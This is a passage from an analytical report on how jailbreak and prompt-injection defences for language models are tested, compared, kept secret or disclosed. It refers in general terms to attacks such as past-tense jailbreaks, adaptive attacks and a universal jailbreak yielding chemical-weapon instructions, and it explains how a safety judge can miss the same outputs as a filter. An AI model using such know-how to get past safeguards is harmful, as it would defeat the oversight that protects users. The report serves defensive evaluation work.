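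Conferences can also let authors answer "no" and give a reason. EMNLP's form already allowed this, but almost half of the reasons were poor. Letting authors admit a gap seems to help only if someone reads the explanation and treats an honest one fairly.

None of these studies separates the effect of a reporting checklist from the care that authors would have taken without one. A conference could separate them by giving the checklist to a random half of its authors before they submit, so that careful teams would be about equally common in both halves. Readers who did not know which half each paper came from could count the missing facts, and another team could rerun a sample of the experiments. For papers on defences, the organisers could also pay skilled attackers to spend equal time attacking a sample from each half. If the checklist made conclusions more accurate, fewer robustness claims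 should fail in the half that used it.

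## What keeps researchers and companies from adopting shared tools?

Teams that want to test a defence can already download a harness, a set of attacks and a checklist for free. Many still build their own tests, or publish too little for anyone to repeat them. This is partly due to carelessness. Researchers also disagree about what to measure, and companies have reasons to keep attacks and results private.

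### A problem that is hard to define

Everyone who uses a shared test has to accept its definition of the problem. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that security research on language models lacks a clear definition. Work on adversarial images had one, in which the attacker could change each colour value only up to a fixed limit and succeeded if the model mislabelled the image. After a decade, researchers still have not solved that problem. Rando and colleagues consider the newer problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

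In research on adversarial images, the limit on how far colour values could be changed meant that every team tested against the same kind of attacker. Someone who writes jailbreaks can type anything, and in some threat models can also retrain the model or remove parts of it. Success is also hard to define. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the output is harmful, but the user has not found a meaningful weakness.

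A defence can also miss the same harmful responses as the judge used to evaluate it. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses and a filter blocks 80 of them. If the judge works in the same way as the filter, it will miss the 20 that got through, and the measured attack success rate will be zero. A judge that also missed a fifth of harmful responses, but independently of the filter, would catch about 16 of the 20. A harness with one standard judge could make this worse, because developers could build filters that imitate the judge.

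Rando and colleagues want authors to state why they are doing the research. A paper that exposes a real vulnerability can use a vague measure if the harm is clear. For example, showing that a model can produce harmful content is useful even if nobody can say exactly how harmful that content is. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a narrower, formal problem. Rando and colleagues say the field could have studied jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, or to a bounded change in a sentence, but has largely avoided such problems.

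Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and propose more specific remedies in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). One is to test a single, simple kind of harm at a time, such as obeying an instruction to use slurs. A program can detect a slur far more reliably than a judge can rate harmfulness in general. Separate tests would also avoid mixing robustness with developers' design choices. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it.

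Another remedy is to test attacks on a task that testers know can be solved. Researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack that fails to extract the key is too weak, because a working input exists. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failure could mean either a strong defence or a weak attack. Researchers testing image defences could tell these apart by removing the limit on the attacker, since an unlimited attack should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not work for language models, where even unlimited automated attacks often fail against undefended systems.

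Finding the hidden key is a good test of a search algorithm, but it may not predict how well the algorithm finds jailbreaks. A model might have thousands of working jailbreaks and only one input that releases the key, so an attack that is good at finding any one of many weaknesses could look useless on this test.

Both proposals would make tests somewhat less realistic. A limit on how far an attacker can change a sentence would exclude many tactics that work for human attackers, such as building up to a request over several turns. A test with slurs would be weak evidence of whether a model gives instructions for a weapon. Schwinn's team also wants academics to concentrate on open models, which leaves out the filters and account monitoring that protect commercial products. They acknowledge this "reality gap". Their examples include a jailbreak that people found and the automated attacks of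 the time had missed. It put harmful requests into the past tense and worked on most leading models.

The proposal from Rando and colleagues would lose less realism because it keeps a separate place for studies of real vulnerabilities. But those studies, which most interest buyers and regulators, would remain hard to compare. The two proposals are compatible, since Schwinn's team presents simple objectives as a complement to realistic tests. A shared harness could include the hidden key for comparing attack algorithms and a full agent for comparing products, as long as nobody averages the two scores.

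Some researchers reject the pessimism, arguing that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving against typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. The UK institute found that its experts needed hours instead of minutes to break some models but still succeeded every time, which fits both views.

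### Open attacks or secret ones

JailbreakBench requires entrants to publish their attack prompts so that other teams can rerun them, while MLCommons keeps its attacks secret.

| | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories covered and the selection method | The specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| Judge | The scoring rules, stages and measured error rates | The models used, their instructions and the decision thresholds |
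| Results | Each system's grade and Resilience Gap, and averages by hazard and attack category | Each system's results by hazard and attack category, and its responses |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding material. The first is that attackers could misuse it, since a working prompt saves them time and expertise. The danger is greater for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. MLCommons cannot take back anything it publishes, so the team assessed each item by the worst realistic harm it could cause rather than the most likely one. The second reason is that developers can train a model on public prompts or tune it to score well with a public judge, and its score will rise even if it is no more secure.

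The risk of misuse is a weaker reason to withhold the attacks themselves than to withhold the details of the test. All twelve attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a determined attacker could probably find many of them. Publishing the finished prompts would still show which versions work best and save the attacker the work of adapting the attacks. The risk that developers will train to the test seems a stronger reason to withhold the prompts, because even a developer who knows all twelve attacks cannot memorise the exact prompts without seeing them.

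Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. MLCommons' published error rates for its judge cannot be right for the benchmark's own responses, because they imply a negative rate of unsafe answers. An outside team could resolve this by labelling a sample of the saved responses, but would need MLCommons' permission to see them. Outside access so far has included a review of the attack software by an MLCommons member organisation. A member has some stake in the benchmark's reputation, so its approval is weaker evidence than an unaffiliated reviewer's would be.

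As a compromise, MLCommons' older safety benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. A much better score on the practice set suggests that the developer trained on it. But according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a company can't see which hidden prompts its system failed, and it can't obtain the official judge. The organisers reply that the test has enough prompts to limit the effect of wrong verdicts. More prompts reduce the effect of random errors, but they don't help if the judge consistently misclassifies one system's style of refusal, as happened with Claude 2.1.

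Some of the secrecy comes from poor measurement. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that organisations working against child sexual exploitation would benefit from seeing each system's results for that hazard. MLCommons agreed in principle, but decided to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error. It cannot yet calculate adequate margins because the judge returns a verdict without a measure of certainty.

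Other organisers have tried to protect a test without hiding it completely. JBDistill regenerates its prompts so that memorising old ones doesn't help, while SORRY-Bench controls access to its dataset and releases it in numbered versions. A government body could also run the test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers developers voluntary testing on unseen data in an isolated environment, with common metrics and scoring. Its first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video rather than security, but a security test could follow the same design.

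For reports with dangerous details, the most practical remedy is STREAM's rule that a statement from an independent body can replace those details. The sample report by McCaslin and colleagues shows how much a company can still disclose safely. It removes a pathogen's name and the laboratory steps from a test question but keeps the question's form and difficulty (54th percentile).

MLCommons could use the same arrangement to check its judge. A government institute could label a few hundred of the hidden responses and publish the judge's error rates separately for plain requests and jailbreaks. Readers would have to trust the institute, but they would no longer rely on MLCommons alone. The institute would need to state what it had tested, because readers would learn almost nothing from a confirmation that it had received the files.

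### Are new attacks worth more than reruns?

Researchers often complain that they can publish a new attack or benchmark, but not the work of rerunning or maintaining an old one. Schwinn and colleagues predict that many researchers will lack the resources or incentive to retest other people's language-model defences, though they support this with argument rather than figures.

The available counts are consistent with the complaint but don't prove it. Reuel's team found results from only one party for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined. RobustML, which relied on volunteers to attack published image defences, received too few attacks. Yu's team found 210 safety benchmarks to review, so researchers have enough reason to build new ones. But a lack of money or access could also explain why so few teams repeat each other's tests.

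Retests do seem to earn credit when they cover many methods at once or overturn earlier claims. Earlier researchers used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, by Schwinn's count, and their papers became some of the best known in the field. Nasr's team then broke twelve language-model defences in 2025, which suggests that Schwinn's prediction was too gloomy. The reviews by Hong's and Xu's teams also reran many attacks. A paper that confirmed the published rate for a single defence would be much less exciting, although the result would help later researchers.

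Conferences already have the data to measure this bias. They could compare acceptance rates for submissions that mainly retest old methods and submissions that propose new ones, using submissions that reviewers rated similarly for technical quality. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much of the shortage of reruns comes from reviewers rejecting them and how much from researchers never attempting them.

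Researchers seem to have little incentive to maintain shared benchmarks, because bug fixes are hard to turn into a paper. The best evidence is AgentDojo, which academics built but government staff at CAISI spent several days repairing. Their work made the benchmark more useful to everyone. Funders could pay for maintenance through the grant that creates a benchmark or a later grant to another team.

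Researchers also keep using old benchmarks after their faults become known. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told The Markup (*Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, 2024) that a widely used benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to compare new models with previous ones. A team may prefer an outdated benchmark with fifty published results to a better one with none. The organisers of a new benchmark can reduce this advantage by running some older systems on it before release.

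Schwinn and colleagues suggest that reviewers change the incentives by discouraging attacks that have no open-source implementation and asking for tests against a broad, well-documented set of attacks instead of only the latest one. This would make results easier to compare, but reviewers who applied it rigidly would reward defences for stopping old attacks. Reviewers should also ask for an adaptive attack and allow exceptions for attacks that are too dangerous to release, perhaps based on a statement from an independent party.

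### The price of a fair test

Adaptive tests can cost much more than static ones, which might lead an academic group to run only the static test. AgentDojo's 629 security cases cost about $35 to run on GPT-4o in 2024, or 5.6 cents each. AutoDojo, its adaptive successor, tested ten defences on five models with 389 cases for each pairing, or 19,450 in total. At AgentDojo's 2024 price, running each case once with a fixed attack would cost about $1,100. If an adaptive attacker reran every case in each of six rounds, the cost would rise to about $6,500, plus the cost of the attacking model. These estimates are rough because prices and task lengths vary.

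Human attackers cost more. Nasr's competition offered $20,000 in prizes, and the organisers also had to build the challenges and check the results. Few groups could do this for every new defence, but several could pay for one competition and enter their defences together. The results would also be easier to compare, because the same attackers would face every defence.

A harness can save money by abandoning weak attacks early. FAR.AI tried each combination of techniques on eight requests before deciding whether to use it on more. Schwinn and colleagues propose another way to save money: studying small open models of around 7 billion parameters. Nobody has yet made even these reliably robust, so they are still useful for research. But results from small models may not apply to large ones. For example, Ministral-8B appeared safe because it could not understand disguised requests.

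Researchers can't get access to a model that no longer exists, however much funding they have. In 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou developed attacks on open models that also worked on leading commercial ones. Some of the commercial models soon resisted these attacks. Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether the companies made the models themselves more robust or just blocked the known attacks. If the companies just blocked the known attacks, a slightly changed version might work, and a later paper that reported a low success rate for the original would mislead its readers.

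Their remedy is a research service that keeps fixed versions of a model available for a guaranteed period. The company would have to reserve hardware for old models and keep them online despite their known weaknesses, so it would probably limit access to registered researchers. Even one year of guaranteed access would help, since another team could repeat a test soon after it is published. Until companies offer this, a benchmark that includes commercial models should also include a few open ones, which anyone can store and test again.

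### Permission to attack

Researchers who test a commercial model usually have to accept the provider's terms of service. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting around a model's guardrails. A jailbreak test has to attempt exactly that. The terms differed in detail, and the companies changed them at unpredictable times. Legal disputes would take place in Texas for xAI and in Hangzhou for DeepSeek.

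This is a particular problem for a shared harness, which sends the same attacks to several providers. A test that one company permits may break another's rules, and the team running it might have to leave that company out. Davidson and colleagues' comparison of what the terms prohibit shows legal uncertainty, but they did not study how often companies enforce those terms. The uncertainty alone could still deter a student or a small laboratory that depends on its account.

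In July 2023, many companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found the results uneven more than a year later. Some companies rewarded people who found security flaws, but leading companies' terms still prohibited independent safety research, in effect threatening researchers with bans or legal action.

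Researchers who find a jailbreak may be unable to share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's rules forbid them to discuss a jailbreak elsewhere without consent, even after the company has fixed it.

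These agreements conflict with a public record of the strongest known attack on each system, like the one RobustBench keeps for image classifiers. If someone broke a defended model under such an agreement, the record would still show the older, lower attack success rate. The agreements also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. Google says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't establish xAI's motive, but he and Gleave suspect that fear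 of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could later help to prove negligence.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably gain from more outside testing. Still, the two name the programmes whose rules they describe, so readers can check them. Anthropic already runs a more open programme, which covers jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies.

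*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a "safe harbour" that would give researchers legal protection from lawsuits over authorised safety tests and technical protection from account suspensions. Researchers would lose both protections if they misused sensitive information or ignored responsible disclosure practices. Companies can already make these promises on their websites without waiting for a law. If several adopted the same wording, a benchmark team could check one set of conditions instead of a different set for each company.

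Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep non-disclosure agreements for full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade their severity, notify every affected company at the same time and publish statistics on how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work in ordinary software security since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but the tool is at an early stage and depends on companies to respond.

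A clearing house could also make jailbreak severity grades comparable across companies. Each company now grades severity by its own rules, often unpublished, and has a reason to grade leniently. Two companies can therefore give the same jailbreak different grades, much as two judges can give different success rates for the same responses. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its partners could test the scale by independently grading the same set of jailbreaks and publishing how often they agreed.

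### When a provider can keep its result private

Even a team with the money and permission to test a system may be unable to publish the result. MLCommons introduced a benchmarking policy to balance giving developers notice and a practice test before the official one with giving the public timely results for as many systems as possible. The policy also lets a provider decline publication in some circumstances.

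Some providers have kept their systems out of published benchmark results. On one results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades for three systems and lists three others that qualified but do not appear in the results: Grok-3-Preview from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results, but MLCommons doesn't say which provider did which.

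Such omissions can make a whole field look safer. Suppose six systems give unsafe responses to 2%, 3%, 4%, 10%, 12% and 15% of requests, an average of 7.7%. If the providers of the three worst systems withdraw, the published average falls to 3%, although none of the systems has changed. There is no evidence that the three missing systems on MLCommons' page would have scored badly, but readers can't rule it out. A provider that expects a poor grade has the most to gain from withdrawing.

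MLCommons names the systems missing from its results, which at least lets a buyer ask the provider why. A stricter policy would make providers decide whether to be included before they know how well they will do. The deadline would have to come before the practice test, because that test uses the official judge and closely predicts the official score.

Providers' ability to decline publication did not affect MLCommons' first full jailbreak results. According to Maple and colleagues, the provider of an open-weight model can decline only if the model's licence or terms prohibit benchmarking, and none of the eight models' terms did. This ability will matter more when MLCommons adds closed models, because their providers control access to them.

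### Too many standards

Several organisations are now writing rules for the same kinds of test. In July 2026, four researchers at China Mobile submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), defines 55 metrics in four groups. Some measure resistance to jailbreaks and to instructions hidden in web pages, which overlaps with MLCommons' work and AgentDojo. Others cover bias, invented facts and whether an operator can shut the agent down.

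The draft is a working document with no standing as a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone replaces or updates it. It is still useful for showing how similar tests can produce incompatible numbers. Every metric is a pass rate:

pass rate = test cases passed ÷ all test cases

Under the draft, an agent that doesn't respond in time fails the case, whereas many jailbreak tests treat an empty reply as a refusal. Suppose an agent faces 100 jailbreaks, refuses 85, gives harmful answers to 5 and times out on 10. Its pass rate under the draft would be 85%. A conventional jailbreak test could report an attack success rate of 5%, which a reader might take to mean the agent was safe 95% of the time.

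The formula also leaves out the number of attempts, so an agent that resists one attempt and an agent that resists fifty could both score 100%. Han and colleagues want to combine the results into security ratings, but if a rating were a simple average of the 55 metrics, an agent that failed every jailbreak test and passed everything else would score 98%.

The IETF has other drafts on the subject, including *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (2026), which was revised in October and covers matters such as how agents register, find each other and control access. It sets requirements rather than tests, so the two drafts could complement each other. MLCommons has contributed advice on responsible disclosure to the international standards project ISO/IEC 42119-8. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard add two more sets of expectations.

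Some overlap between standards is healthy, because a second implementation can reveal mistakes in the first and the standards bodies have different purposes. But each new standard may mean another round of tests for a company, and the company could choose whichever standard it scores best on. Researchers who want to compare two companies may then find that they used different standards.

The organisations could reduce the problem without agreeing on a single benchmark if they required the same basic record for every attack, including the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the response and whether the run failed. A program could then calculate both the IETF draft's pass rate and a conventional attack success rate from the same 100 responses. This would remove differences that come only from the scoring rules, though it would not help with tests that use different attacks.

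### Who could require shared tools?

Voluntary adoption of shared tools has been slow, so some of the pressure to adopt them may have to come from journals, conferences, research funders, and organisations that buy or regulate AI systems.

| Lever | Is it in force? | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Conference rules | Yes, in part. USENIX Security requires authors to share artifacts or justify withholding them. | The essential checklist items, and an adaptive test for every new defence |
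| Funders' conditions | DARPA required shared tests and methods in the 1980s. There is no known general equivalent for AI security today. | Money for maintenance, reruns and human attackers |
| Purchasing requirements | No general requirement. Buyers can consult MLCommons' grades if they wish. | A completed checklist from every supplier, with results on one common test |
| Regulation | Mostly voluntary guidance on testing methods. California is considering stronger rules. | Saved logs, access for independent testers and protection from retaliation |

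Conference rules are the easiest to extend, because reviewers already examine the papers and authors want them accepted. USENIX Security could add questions about the number of attempts and the judge without creating a new organisation. But these rules don't apply to a company that publishes its safety results on its own website. They also don't require authors to use the same harness, so two papers with excellent artifacts can still report rates that can't be compared.

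DARPA's speech-recognition programme, which controlled the money that competitors needed, provides stronger historical evidence for the influence of funders. A funder could set the same conditions for defences against prompt injection, with an independent team to attack every entry. It would also be well placed to pay for maintenance. One influential test could again narrow the field's research, so the funder should keep updating the attacks and reserve some money for work that doesn't fit the test.

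Large buyers could influence companies that have no interest in academic publication. A bank choosing an AI assistant, for example, could ask three suppliers for results from the same prompt-injection test, run with the same number of attempts. It should ask for the attack success rates and the attacker's budget as well as the grade, because a grade alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Small buyers have little bargaining power, so they might need a public agency or an industry group to write the requirements.

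Regulators could compel companies to disclose, but requiring tests doesn't by itself make the results comparable. McCaslin and colleagues observed in 2025 that leading AI companies had committed to testing for dangerous capabilities under their own policies, in promises to the White House, and under the European Union's code of practice. But there was no widely used standard for documenting those tests, and the companies' reports varied a great deal.

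But government pressure can work quickly. After the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks and published the severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, which had faced less outside pressure, remained closed. This is one case, and Anthropic may have had other reasons, but the timing supports their interpretation.

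California may go further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites state recommendations of 16 November 2026 for strengthening California's AI safety laws. It also cites the governor's announcement two days later of next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Companies do not yet have to follow these plans.

If legislators write binding rules, they should avoid naming one fixed set of attacks, because developers would learn to pass it and it would soon be out of date. They could instead require companies to state the attacker's budget, keep the logs and let qualified outsiders try new attacks. A regulator could then update the recommended harness without changing the law.
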